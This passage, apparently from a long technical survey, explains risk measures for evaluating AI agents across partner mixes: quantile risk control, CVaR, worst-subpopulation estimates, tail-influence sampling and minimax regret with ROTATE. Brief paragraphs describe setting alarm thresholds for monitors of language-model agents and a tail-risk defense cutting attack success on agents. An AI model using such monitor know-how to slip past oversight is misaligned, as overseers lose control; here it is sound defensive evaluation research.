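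Comparing several agents requires a further correction. If 20 agents each fail with exactly 5% of partners, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes a 59-partner test. Snell and colleagues divide d by the number of agents, which raises the required sample from 59 partners to 117 when there are 20 agents.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, argue that the staircase is too pessimistic. They derive tighter limits from the probabilities of how new results will fall among the old ones. On the same kind of image task, when they limited the average of the quantiles over a range of levels, their method reduced the gap between the permitted and actual risk from 0.31 to 0.07. The method still assumes that the test data and later data are drawn independently from the same distribution.

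### Use with language models and agents

Zollo and colleagues applied quantile risk control to the choice of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They tested 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries and required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness did not meet this requirement, so they chose the most helpful prompt that did.

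*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) has since used order statistics to set alarm thresholds for monitors of language-model agents. It finds that 69 harmless cases are enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but 23 are not.

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, forecast the hourly ratings of 50 agents, with intervals meant to contain 80% of later ratings. The intervals met this target on average, but they contained only 65% of later ratings for the 15 agents with the most disputed ratings. Calculating separate intervals for those agents brought the share back to 80% and made the intervals 22% wider. A test that lets an agent fail with up to 5% of its partners has the same weakness, because the agent can pass while failing with every member of a group that makes up 4% of the mix.

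*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single quantile with a weighted average of all the quantiles beyond a cutoff. Unlike a single quantile, this average rises whenever the worst outcomes become worse. Before a language-model agent acts, the system samples several possible outcomes, scores how unsafe each one is, and averages the highest scores, giving the most weight to the worst. It then compares this average with what remains of a safety budget for the whole task. In one set of tests with Llama 3 70B, attacks succeeded 43.5% of the time with this system, compared with 87.75% without a defense and 71.25% with the best of four other defenses.

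## Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which bankers also call expected shortfall, is the average partner score over the worst share alpha of the mix. At a tail level of 10%, the worst tenth of Open's partners consists of all the saboteurs (1% of the mix), all the exploitative partners (4%) and half of the erratic ones (5%). Their average score is (1 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 6) / 10 = 3.4. The same calculation gives 5.0 for Guarded and 4.7 for Closed. Unlike a lower quantile, CVaR reflects how bad the worst scores are. If Open lost a million points with each exploitative partner, its CVaR would be about −400,000.

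| Tail level | Open | Guarded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 10% | 3.40 | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| 20% | 5.45 | 5.75 | 4.85 |
| 100% | 8.29 | 7.00 | 4.97 |

CVaR equals the ordinary average at a tail level of 100% and the minimum at very small levels, and it changes gradually in between. Moving 0.1% of the mix from exploitative to cooperative partners makes Open's 5% quantile jump to 6 but raises its 5% CVaR only from 0.8 to 0.9.

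Many papers use losses instead of scores, so their CVaR is the average of the highest losses. Some write 95% for a tail of 5%. A common shortcut averages all scores at or below the quantile. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR this way before giving a more general formula. The shortcut works only if no sizable group of partners has exactly the quantile score. All of Open's erratic partners score 6, so the shortcut would average over 15% of the mix instead of 10% and give 4.27.

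### Three equivalent formulas

One formula averages the lower quantiles at all levels up to alpha:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ q(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = α,

where q(t) is the lower quantile at level t. For Open, q(t) is 0 up to 1%, 1 from there to 5%, and 6 from there to 10%. The average is 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.4. This must equal the average over the worst tenth, because the quantiles are just the partner scores read off in order from the worst upward.

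R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced a formula that needs no sorting in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000). The evaluator picks a threshold h and measures how far each partner score X falls short of it. The shortfall, written (h − X)₊, is h − X if the score is below h and 0 otherwise. CVaR is the highest value that this expression can reach for any h:

h − E[(h − X)₊] / α,

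where E stands for the average over the mix. With h = 6, Open falls short by 6 with saboteurs and by 5 with exploitative partners. The average shortfall is 0.01 × 6 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.26, and the expression equals 6 − 0.26 / 0.1 = 3.4. With h = 5 or h = 7, it equals only 2.9.

The best threshold h is always the alpha-quantile. Raising h slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and the subtracted term by that amount times the fraction of partners below h, divided by alpha. Raising h therefore increases the result until the fraction below h reaches alpha. At that point only the worst-scoring fraction alpha of partners have a shortfall, so dividing the average shortfall across all partners by alpha gives the average shortfall within the tail. Subtracting this from h gives the average score within the tail.

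The remaining formula defines CVaR as the lowest average an adversary can produce by changing the partners' shares, if no share may be multiplied by more than 1/α. At α = 10%, each type may become up to ten times as common. To lower Open's average the most, the adversary raises saboteurs from 1% to 10% and exploitative partners from 4% to 40%, then fills the remaining 50% with erratic partners. Open now averages 0 + 0.4 + 3.0 = 3.4. The adversary always does best by raising the worst partners to their limit first, then the next worst, until the shares add up to 100%. The resulting mix is the worst tail of the original mix, a share α of all partners, scaled up by 1/α.

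CVaR is therefore also a guarantee that Open will average at least 3.4 in any mix where no partner type is more than ten times as common as the evaluator estimated. This is useful to an evaluator who trusts the estimated shares only to within a factor of ten. The guarantee doesn't cover a type missing from the estimated mix, because ten times a share of zero is zero. Other limits on how the mix may change lead to other distributionally robust scores, which have their own section.

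### Coherence

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of financial risk, and CVaR meets all of them. For partner scores, monotonicity means that if one agent scores at least as high as another with every partner, its summary must be at least as high. Translation invariance means that one extra point with every partner raises the summary by one point. Positive homogeneity means that converting the scores from dollars to cents multiplies the summary by 100. Subadditivity, in terms of scores, means that if an agent does two tasks with each partner, the summary of its total scores must be at least the sum of the summaries for the separate tasks.

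A popular way of penalizing unreliable agents, subtracting the variance of the partner scores from their average, violates monotonicity. An agent that scores 5 with every partner gets 5. An agent that scores 5 with half its partners and 15 with the other half has an average of 10 and a variance of 25, so it gets −15, even though it does at least as well as the first agent with every partner.

Lower quantiles violate subadditivity, as in the earlier example of the agent that bargains and then arranges a delivery. That agent mishandles each task with 4% of partners, independently. Its 5% CVaR is 0.2 for each task, because the worst 5% of partners consist of the 4% it fails with and another 1% it succeeds with. For the total score, the worst 5% consist of the 0.16% of partners who meet both faults and another 4.84% who meet one, so the CVaR is 0.968, which is above the 0.4 obtained by adding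 the two tasks' CVaRs. If the same 4% of partners met both faults, the CVaR of the total would equal 0.4. An evaluator who has tested the tasks separately can add the two CVaRs to get a lower limit for the CVaR of the total, without knowing whether the faults affect the same partners.

Anirudha Majumdar and Marco Pavone argued in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) that robots should use measures that meet these four conditions and two more. The first is that the measure should depend only on how likely each cost is, not on which circumstances produce it. The second is that if two costs always rise and fall together, so that neither can offset the other, their risks should add up. CVaR meets all six conditions. Two other measures common in robotics do not, because penalizing variance can violate monotonicity and value at risk can violate subadditivity.

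Some of the conditions are debatable when partners are people. If only probabilities matter, an agent gets the same summary whether its worst partners are a random tenth of its users or a tenth who all speak the same minority language. Positive homogeneity implies that losing $10,000 is ten times as bad as losing $1,000, which is wrong if the larger loss would bankrupt the user. Researchers who reject homogeneity use a wider class of "convex" risk measures, which includes CVaR.

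### Setting the tail level and checking forecasts

The tail level can determine which agent scores best. In the running example, Closed has the highest CVaR at levels below 7%, Guarded between 7% and 23%, and Open above 23%. There is no accepted rule for choosing the level. Liu and colleagues, who fine-tune language models to avoid rare harmful replies, think it unlikely that one level suits all applications and users. Medical advice calls for a smaller tail than casual conversation. They train a single model that takes the level as an input so that an operator can set it later, but an evaluator comparing two agents must still choose a level.

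In its 2016 rules on market risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced the 1% quantile with the average of the worst 2.5% of results. For normally distributed results, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations below the mean.

The same rules still rely on quantiles for backtesting, the comparison of past forecasts with later results. A forecast of the 5% quantile is easy to check, since about 5% of later results should fall below it. CVaR can't be checked with such a simple count. Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that no scoring rule makes the true CVaR the best forecast in every case. The underlying problem is that two groups of partners with the same CVaR can have a different CVaR when pooled, which can't happen with averages. Suppose an agent scores 3 with everyone in one group. In another group of the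 same size, it scores 1 with a quarter of the partners and 5 with the rest. Its 50% CVaR is 3 in each group, but 2.5 when the groups are pooled. Averaging the CVaRs of separate groups can therefore make the agent look better than it is.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel weakened the objection in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (2016) by showing that a suitable scoring rule exists for forecasts that state the quantile and CVaR together. The objection also matters less for AI agents than for banks. A bank's portfolio changes constantly and yields one result a day, whereas an evaluator can run a fixed agent with a thousand new partners and estimate CVaR again.

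### The worst subpopulation

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) arrived at CVaR from a question about fairness. They asked how badly a fixed prediction model can perform on any group that makes up at least a share alpha of the population, without naming the groups in advance. The worst average over all such groups is the CVaR. They present this as a version of Rawls's difference principle. Unlike Rawls's worst-off group, theirs has a minimum size, so a single saboteur among a billion partners could not decide the result.

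Naming groups in advance is difficult because disadvantages can combine. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors differ significantly between groups defined by age and race together, but this doesn't show up when the errors are broken down by age alone or by race alone.

Their method lets the evaluator choose the attributes, written Z, by which groups may differ. For partners, these might be the language they speak, the model they run on and their experience with the task. The goal is to estimate the CVaR of μ(Z), the expected result with partners who have attributes Z. The evaluator cannot observe μ(Z), only single results, which also depend on luck, and most combinations of attributes will occur once or not at all. Taking the worst tenth of the single results would therefore mistake bad luck for bad partners, as with Agent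 X.

Li and colleagues therefore estimate the CVaR in two stages. They split the data into several parts, set one aside, and train a statistical model of any kind on the others to predict results from attributes. They then apply the model to the part they set aside and calculate the CVaR of its predictions with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

Any errors in the predictions carry over into this first estimate, so Li and colleagues add a correction. For scores, the evaluator takes the cases whose predictions fall in the worst share alpha, averages their actual scores minus their predicted scores, and adds the result to the first estimate. If the predictions for the worst tenth average 3.0 but the actual scores average 3.6, the corrected estimate is 3.6. Li and colleagues repeat the procedure with each part set aside in turn and average the estimates.

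The evaluator uses some of the data to find the worst partners and the rest to measure them, as when retesting the lowest-scoring partner. If the predictions identify the wrong partners, the corrected estimate will tend to be too high, because no other group of the same size has a lower average than the true tail.

Li and colleagues prove that with n observations, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average, even if the error of the predictions shrinks more slowly, at a rate of about 1/∛n. The proof assumes that μ(Z) is spread smoothly around the quantile, which rules out lumps like those in the running example. Li and colleagues also derive error bounds for finite samples. One depends on how well the predictions work on new data and not on the number of attributes, so the attributes could include a plain-text description. The bounds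 contain the factor 1/α, so halving the tail level α doubles them.

Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group that the evaluator wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%. Alternatively, the evaluator can set a minimum acceptable average and calculate α*, the smallest tail level at which the CVaR still meets it. They call this a certificate of robustness, and a smaller α* is better.

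Suppose the minimum acceptable average is 4. At tail levels α between 5% and 15%, Open's CVaR is (0.04 + 6 × (α − 0.05)) / α, which equals 4 at α* = 13%. Open therefore averages at least 4 with every group that makes up 13% or more of the mix. α* is 5% for Guarded and 3% for Closed.

The floor affects the ranking just as the tail level does. With a floor of 5, α* is 10% for Guarded and about 18% for Open, while Closed has no α* because even its overall average, 4.97, is below the floor. A floor may be easier to justify than a tail level, though, because an evaluator could set it at the score where a person would do equally well without the agent.

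### The cost of a small tail

If an evaluator tests 100 partners at a tail level of 5%, the CVaR estimate is the average of only five scores. Exploitative partners and saboteurs together make up exactly 5% of the mix, so Open's true 5% CVaR is its average score with them, 0.8. However, 12% of random samples of 100 will include two or fewer of these partners. Partners with a score of 6 or more then fill at least three of the five places in the tail, and the observed CVaR is at least 3.6. Over many evaluations of 100 partners, the observed CVaR would average about 1.7, more than twice the true value. With 1,000 partners, it would average about 1.1.

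The estimate tends to be too high because the evaluator picks the threshold h that gives the highest value in the sample, and this value is on average higher than the value at the true quantile. Noise in the individual scores tends to lower the estimate, as it does for the minimum, but the two errors may not cancel out.

CVaR is easier to estimate at a tail level of 10% in this example, but with 100 partners the standard error of Open's CVaR is still about 1.1, compared with 0.19 for its average. Comparing two agents takes less data if both meet the same partners. Open and Guarded both score 0 with saboteurs and 6 with erratic partners, so Guarded's observed lead in 10% CVaR is usually 0.4 points for each exploitative partner in the sample. A sample of 100 contains at least one exploitative partner 98% of the time.

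A guaranteed lower limit requires testing more partners. Because CVaR is an average of quantiles, the staircase method of quantile risk control also gives a limit for CVaR. With the simplest staircase, which allows the same margin at every score, the share of partners counted as having the worst possible score stays above 5% until the evaluator has tested about 600 partners, so until then the 95% confidence limit for the 5% CVaR is the worst possible score. More refined staircases need fewer partners, but no method that works for every distribution can use fewer than 59, the number needed to rule out a failing share of 5%.

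### Tail-Influence Sampling

An evaluator can also reduce the amount of data needed by choosing more carefully where to collect it. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this when CVaR is the average result over the worst share alpha of complete runs. Because this CVaR is calculated over runs, it cannot distinguish Agent X's bad luck from Agent Y's bad partners.

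The method requires that the evaluator can start from any state, such as a position in a game, and sample what happens after a given action. The evaluator must decide how many samples to take for each pair of state and action. Common states may be entirely predictable, while rare ones may determine how bad the worst runs are. Bourigault and colleagues first run a small pilot that samples every pair equally often, and fit a model of the environment to the results. From this model they calculate each pair's tail influence, σ, which measures how much the randomness of one sample from that pair affects the CVaR estimate.

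With n samples, a pair adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error of the final estimate. For a fixed total number of samples, the error is smallest if each pair gets samples in proportion to its σ. The method follows this rule but reserves a few samples for every pair, and uses only samples drawn after the pilot for the final estimate. If the pilot misses a rare disaster, the pair that leads to it gets too few samples. An "anchored" version therefore averages the shares based on σ with shares based on how often runs visit each pair.

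In CliffWalking, a simple game in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside a cliff, the method reduced the squared error at a 10% tail level by 76% compared with complete runs of the same total length, and by 41% compared with sampling in proportion to visits. It reduced the error by only 18% compared with a similar method designed to estimate the mean.

The results for language models were more mixed. In one test, six models answered multiple-choice questions and then reviewed their own answers, with six calls per run. For two of the models, the plain method did worse than sampling every pair equally. The anchored version's error was between 6% and 9% of the error from equal sampling. On questions about company accounts, with three calls per run, the anchored version did better than complete runs for Phi-4-mini at the larger budgets but worse for Qwen3-4B. All these tests sampled from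 frozen response distributions, not from live models.

The same principle applies to partners. If the shares of the mix are known, Open's 10% CVaR is a weighted average of its scores with saboteurs (weight 0.1), exploitative partners (0.4) and erratic partners (0.5). Additional episodes with cooperative partners don't affect it, although these partners make up 60% of a random sample. If results are about equally noisy with all types, the evaluator should give 10% of the episodes to saboteurs, 40% to exploitative partners and 50% to erratic ones.

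Bourigault and colleagues also prove that CVaR sometimes adds nothing to the mean. Let x* be the highest possible result, and suppose that less than a share alpha of runs fall short of it. The tail then contains every run that fell short, plus enough perfect runs to fill it up, so

CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) x*) / α.

In a pass-or-fail evaluation, CVaR ranks two agents in the same order as their mean scores if both fail with a smaller share of partners than the tail level alpha. At a 10% tail level, for example, an agent that fails with 3% of partners has a CVaR of 0.7, and one that fails with 2% has a CVaR of 0.8. If both agents fail with more than 10% of partners, both have a CVaR of 0, and their failure rates are more informative. CVaR therefore helps only if the scores distinguish small failures from large ones.

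The accounting questions came close to this case, and on them the anchored version did worse than a similar blend designed for the mean in 15 of 16 comparisons. Bourigault and colleagues recommend using the pilot to check how much the two kinds of influence differ, and using tail influence only if they differ a lot. This rule picked the better method, or a tied one, in 141 of 148 cases.

### Tails of responses, prompts and partners

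Researchers who train language models with CVaR often apply it to something other than partners. Liu and colleagues calculate it over the possible responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. A model that always fails on a tenth of prompts and always succeeds on the rest would score 0.9 by this measure at any tail level, because its responses to any given prompt all score the same.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) treats training as a game in which two models each try to write the response that a judge prefers. It replaces the usual objective, the average probability of winning, with CVaR or with entropic risk, a convex measure that gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes. During training, the model's response is compared with eight sampled opponent responses. At a tail level of 25%, CVaR averages the worst two comparisons,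 and at 12.5% it uses only the worst one, so it equals the minimum.

The tail thus consists of opponents' responses in training but of prompts in the evaluation. Horwitz and colleagues tested small models against eight opponents, five of which were versions of the starting model with different amounts of randomness. A response won if the judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. For each model, they computed the win rate on each prompt and averaged the lowest rates. The main tables pool the eight opponents, while an appendix gives the ratio of CVaR to the mean for each opponent separately. Neither gives an average over the worst opponents. Suppose a model always beats seven opponents and always loses to the eighth. Averaging over opponents first gives a win rate of 87.5% on every prompt, so the CVaR is also 87.5% at every tail level, even though the model's CVaR against the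 eighth opponent alone is 0.

On randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-trained model won 37.1% of comparisons on its worst 12.5% of prompts, compared with 27.1% for the best-performing ordinary baseline in the later comparisons. This result is weaker evidence than it seems for Horwitz and colleagues' claim of robustness without any loss of average performance. The tail contains only 12 or 13 of the 100 prompts, and the reported margins of error, 9.5 and 12.3 points, are about as large as the difference. The baseline also trained with one opponent response at a time instead of eight. According to the appendix, risk-trained and ordinary models that both trained with eight were largely indistinguishable on random prompts, but risk training had a clearer advantage on the most harmful prompts.

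The best model used entropic risk. Across the four sets of prompts, the two CVaR-trained models improved the average over the worst 25% of prompts by 2.0 and 0.3 points. The model that improved by 0.3 points had trained on only the worst of its eight comparisons.

Horwitz and colleagues also report a "robustness ratio", which is CVaR divided by the mean. It rose from 65.6% for the baseline to 69.7% for the best risk-trained model. This ratio can be misleading, even though CVaR itself is coherent. In the running example at the 10% level, the ratio is 41% for Open, 71% for Guarded and 95% for Closed. Closed has the highest ratio, although Guarded has both a higher mean and a higher CVaR.

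In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) apply a tail measure to partners. They train a self-driving planner against simulated traffic in which one or two road users try to cause trouble. They compare the planner's result under each attack with that of a frozen earlier version under the same attack, and give more weight in training to the attacks where the planner falls furthest behind. The attackers come from a model trained to find the planner's weaknesses, not from an estimate of real traffic. The worst 10% of these attacks therefore don't correspond to the worst 10% of drivers, and a tail score over them would not show how often the planner will get into trouble on the road.

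## Minimax regret

A score of 2 is the best that anyone can achieve with a saboteur, but it would be a serious failure with a cooperative partner. The minimum, lower quantiles and CVaR treat these two scores alike. *Regret* distinguishes them by comparing the agent with the *best response*, the policy that scores highest with a given partner. The agent's regret with that partner is the best response's score minus the agent's score. The minimax regret rule selects the agent whose largest regret across partners is smallest.

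The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a discussion of Wald's work. Savage thought choosing the option with the best worst case was far too pessimistic and could lead people to ignore even very informative experiments. For example, if one state of the world is equally terrible whatever a person does, every option has the same worst case, and no experiment can improve it. Savage therefore subtracted each option's result from the best result possible in the same state. He called the difference "loss", but most later writers call it regret.

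The following table gives the regrets in the running example.

| Partner type | Best attainable score | Open's regret | Guarded's regret | Closed's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Erratic | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exploitative | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Saboteur | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Maximum** | | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Minimax regret selects Guarded, which tied for last on the minimum score. For any mix of the five partner types, Guarded will average within 2 points of an imaginary agent that plays the best response to every partner.

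A hopeless partner has no effect on this result. With the Overcooked cook who blocks the delivery spot, every agent has a regret of 0. The saboteur is nearly hopeless, so an agent's regret with it is at most 2 if scores can't be negative. Removing the saboteur would change all three agents' minimums but none of their maximum regrets. But if an agent lost 100 points by handing its savings to the saboteur, its regret would be 102, and that loss should count because a better agent would have avoided it.

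Like the minimum, the maximum regret doesn't depend on shares or duplicates, and adding a partner can never improve it.

### Average regret

An evaluator who knows the mix gains nothing by averaging regrets instead of scores. If w is a partner's share, b the best attainable score and s the agent's score, then

Σ w (b − s) = Σ w b − Σ w s.

The first sum on the right is the same for every agent, so the agent with the highest average score always has the lowest average regret. In the estimated mix, that sum is 8.61. Open's average regret is 8.61 − 8.29 = 0.32, and the same subtraction gives 1.61 for Guarded and 3.64 for Closed.

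The equivalence no longer holds when the evaluator considers only the worst partners. Guarded scores lowest with saboteurs, then with exploitative partners, but its regret is highest with saboteurs and cooperative partners. It loses 2 points with cooperative partners by being too cautious. Average regret over the worst 10% of partners by regret is 2.7 for Open, 2.0 for Guarded and 4.0 for Closed.

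### ROTATE and partners who sabotage

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same equivalence and studies ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates and the team shares one reward. Its "cooperative regret" is the reward a teammate would earn with its best response from a given starting position, minus what it earns with the agent from that position. Developers who knew the mix of teammates could maximize the average score. They usually don't know it, so *ROTATE* proposes minimizing the largest regret over all competent teammates.

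Zero regret with every partner may be impossible. In an example from the same paper, two players each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they grab different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. If the agent takes the first object with probability q, it fails with probability q when paired with the first teammate and 1 − q when paired with the second. A best response never fails, so these probabilities are the agent's regrets. The larger regret is smallest when q is 1/2, where both regrets are 0.5.

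The agent has regret here even though it makes no mistake, because it has to guess which teammate it faces, while each best response is designed for one teammate. If the players repeated the task ten times and the agent could see what the teammate took, it would have to guess only once, and its regret would be 0.5 out of a possible 10. An evaluator can therefore judge a maximum regret properly only by comparing it with the lowest maximum that a single agent could achieve.

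An evaluator can look for the largest regret by training a partner to cause it, much as researchers trained opponents to beat KataGo. Such a partner may learn to sabotage the team. Wang and colleagues show this with a game in which the agent chooses A or B and the teammate chooses X or Y. If the teammate chooses X, the team gets 5 points whatever the agent does. If the teammate chooses Y, the team gets 1 point with A and 0 with B. An agent that always chooses B has a regret of 0 with a teammate who plays X and 1 with a teammate who plays Y, so a teammate trained to maximize regret will play Y. This lowers the team's score by at least 4 points to expose a mistake worth 1 point.

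Their solution is to reward the teammate for competence as well, measured by the score it reaches with its best response. The teammate now maximizes its regret plus λ times this score. In the small game, X is worth 5λ to the teammate and Y is worth 1 + λ, so it switches to X once λ is above 1/4. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that the teammate's competence is at least

(λH + L) / (λ + 1),

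where H is the highest score that any teammate can reach with its best response, and L is the lowest score that any teammate can produce with the agent. In the small game H is 5 and L is 0, so λ = 4 guarantees a competence of at least 4.

A teammate can meet this requirement and still sabotage the agent by cooperating only in positions that its best response would reach. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if a partner comes too close. The robot's best response keeps its distance and never triggers the stop, so the robot counts as competent. An agent that comes too close once can't deliver anything afterwards and has high regret. ROTATE, their training method, therefore measures regret and competence from positions throughout the game, including those reached only when the teammate plays with the agent. Their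 proof covers average competence over these positions, so it doesn't rule out sabotage in a few of them.

One comparison of the two approaches used a five-round game. The players earn a point each round if they both choose H or both choose T, but either player can choose a third action that costs the team a point and ends the game. Teammates trained to maximize regret from the start of the game almost always chose this action in over a third of the 341 possible positions. ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it. Requiring competence only from the start of the game helped less, and the average probability of sabotage was 0.21 even with λ = 5.

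Maximum regret can also depend on how the evaluator defines competence. Suppose the evaluator ignores partners whose best attainable score is below a threshold. In the running example, a threshold of 3 excludes the saboteur but doesn't change the maximum regrets. A threshold of 7 also excludes exploitative partners, which puts Open first with a maximum regret of 1, ahead of Guarded with 2. Wang and colleagues can justify a threshold because they assume that the teammates in the final test act in good faith, but an evaluator worried about hostile partners can't assume that.

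### The ROTATE experiments

ROTATE alternates between training a new high-regret teammate and training the agent with teammates picked at random from all those trained so far. Wang and colleagues tested it on five Overcooked kitchens and on a foraging game in which two players must cooperate to pick up each apple. They compared it with six other training methods, five of which had the same total amount of play. Each task had 9 to 13 test teammates. Some were trained by ordinary self-play, some were trained by a method that produces teammates with incompatible habits, and some were hand-written programs. Each agent played 64 episodes with each teammate, and the main comparison used six training runs per method.

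ROTATE had the highest average on five of the six tasks. In the foraging game, its agents collected 89.5% of the food, compared with 85.8% for the strongest rival, CoMeDi, and 19.0% for agents whose training partners tried to minimize the team's score. On the sixth task, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, the agents trained with score-minimizing partners scored 258.6 points, slightly more than the 251.7 scored by ROTATE's agents.

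Wang and colleagues also report each agent's result with its worst test teammate, as a share of the estimated best possible result with that teammate. ROTATE led on the same five tasks, sometimes narrowly. It scored 79% in the foraging game, compared with 78% for CoMeDi, and 39% in the Counter Circuit kitchen, compared with 38% for the runner-up. Its clearest lead was in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where it scored 42% and the runner-up scored 33%.

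With teammates that imitated recorded human players, ROTATE matched the best rival in all five kitchens, within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues divided each result in this test by what two copies of the imitator achieve together. This is an easier standard than what the best response achieves with the imitator, since an imitator that plays poorly may do better with a partner other than its own copy.

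*JaxAHT*, a later comparison whose corresponding author also co-led the work on ROTATE, found a smaller advantage for ROTATE. It tried up to 140 settings for each method and task, whereas the automated search in the original study sampled 15. ROTATE was among the three strongest methods, along with CoMeDi and a much simpler method that trains with saved copies of self-play agents. Each of the three was best on at least one task. The comparison also used different test teammates and partly different tasks, so better tuning of the other methods may not be the only reason for the smaller advantage.

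### Regret and the best-response ratio

Both studies report test results as the agent's score with a partner divided by the best response's score. With a single partner, this ratio equals 1 − regret / best score, so the ratio and regret rank agents in the same order. They can disagree when the evaluator combines results from different partners. Guarded scores 0 out of 2 with saboteurs and 7 out of 9 with cooperative partners. Its regret is 2 with both, but its ratios are 0 and 0.78.

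| Summary | Open | Guarded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Lowest ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Average ratio, five types equally weighted | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Average ratio, estimated mix | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With equal weights, Closed has the lowest average score, 4.4, but the highest average ratio. Dividing by the best score makes one point with a saboteur count 4.5 times as much as one point with a cooperative partner. The average ratio can therefore rank agents differently from the average score, while average regret always ranks them the same way as the average score.

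The difference is large in real evaluations too. In Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues estimate that the best possible result is 90 points with a program that only plates and delivers soup, and 213 with one of the self-play teammates. A ratio of 0.39 would mean a regret of about 55 points with the program and 130 with the self-play teammate. Each soup is worth 20 points, so the team would lose fewer than three soups with the program and more than six with the self-play teammate.

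If every lost soup matters equally, regret is the better measure. The ratio is more useful for combining games with different scoring scales. A regret of 0.4 is trivial in Overcooked but would be most of the available reward in the foraging game, where the maximum is 0.5. But the ratio makes sense only if a score of 0 has a natural meaning. Adding 10 points to every score in the running example would leave both of Guarded's regrets at 2 but change its ratios from 0 and 0.78 to 0.83 and 0.89. The ratio is also undefined for a partner with whom the best possible score is 0, because it would be 0 divided by 0.

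### Underestimated best responses

Regret and the ratio both require the best response's score, which evaluators can rarely calculate exactly. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses test partners with known abilities, so it can compute the best result achievable with each one. *JaxAHT* can do something similar for a few foraging partners, because its developers can program an ideal teammate for them. For each of the other partners, it trains a policy from scratch by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps with that partner alone. It then tests every such policy with every partner and keeps the highest score for each partner.

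Some of these estimates were still too low. In the benchmark study, agents trained with many different teammates sometimes scored higher with a partner than any of the policies trained as best responses. *JaxAHT* attributes this to skills that carry over from one teammate to another, and notes that a single teammate may be hard to learn from. Longer training may also have contributed, since the benchmark agents in the two-stage methods trained for 30 or 60 million steps, three to six times as long as each best-response policy.

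Wang and colleagues give figures for a similar check on ROTATE. They took five of its teammates from each of two tasks and trained a second best response to each, with twice as much training. In the foraging game, the second policy scored at most 0.010 higher than the first, out of a maximum of 0.5. In Counter Circuit, the two policies differed more:

| Teammate, by training round | First best response | Second best response |
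|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107.2 | 109.0 |
| 6 | 113.4 | 136.8 |
| 7 | 178.4 | 149.3 |
| 12 | 116.1 | 117.5 |
| 18 | 130.3 | 137.3 |

Apart from sampling noise, both sets of policies underestimate the best response by about 6 points or more on average, and each set underestimates it by about a sixth for one teammate. The true best response to a teammate must score at least as high as the better of the two policies, and the better scores average 135.8, compared with 129.1 for the first set and 130.0 for the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic underestimation because the second set scored only 0.9 points higher on average, but this compares two sets of imperfect policies with each other.

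The problem also appears in their training records. In the kitchen where cooks can work alone, estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round of training. True regret can't be negative. The estimate was negative because the agent outperformed the policy that was supposed to be the best response. Wang and colleagues partly blame insufficient training in each round.

An error in the best response's score changes estimated regret by the same amount. Suppose an evaluator in the running example estimates the best response to exploitative partners by training a policy that reaches only 3 points, although 6 are attainable. Open's estimated regret with these partners falls from 5 to 2, and its maximum regret is now 2, the same as Guarded's. The error hides the weakness that put Open in last place. It also distorts the ratio, because Open's 1 point is now a third of the estimated best score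 instead of a sixth.

The evaluator can detect this error because Guarded and Closed both score 5 with exploitative partners and would have a regret of −2. In such cases, *JaxAHT* and Wang and colleagues both raise the estimate to the highest score that any policy has achieved. In the example, the estimate rises to 5 and Open's regret to 4, which is much closer but still one point too low. If scores are noisy, the highest score may be too high, so the evaluator should run new episodes with that policy, as with the lowest-scoring partner.

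An evaluator who needs a guaranteed upper limit on regret can use the game's maximum score in place of the best response's score. If no policy can get more than 9 points with anyone, Open's regret with exploitative partners is at most 8. The best score found so far gives a lower limit of 4, so the true regret is between 4 and 8. Searching for better policies can only raise the lower limit.

Training best responses also takes many steps of play. *JaxAHT* omits the full version of Hanabi from its benchmark because self-play alone typically takes about a billion steps. No human partner would play even 10 million, so evaluators have to use agents that imitate people or a reference score that is easier to reach.

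### Chernoff and the choice of alternatives

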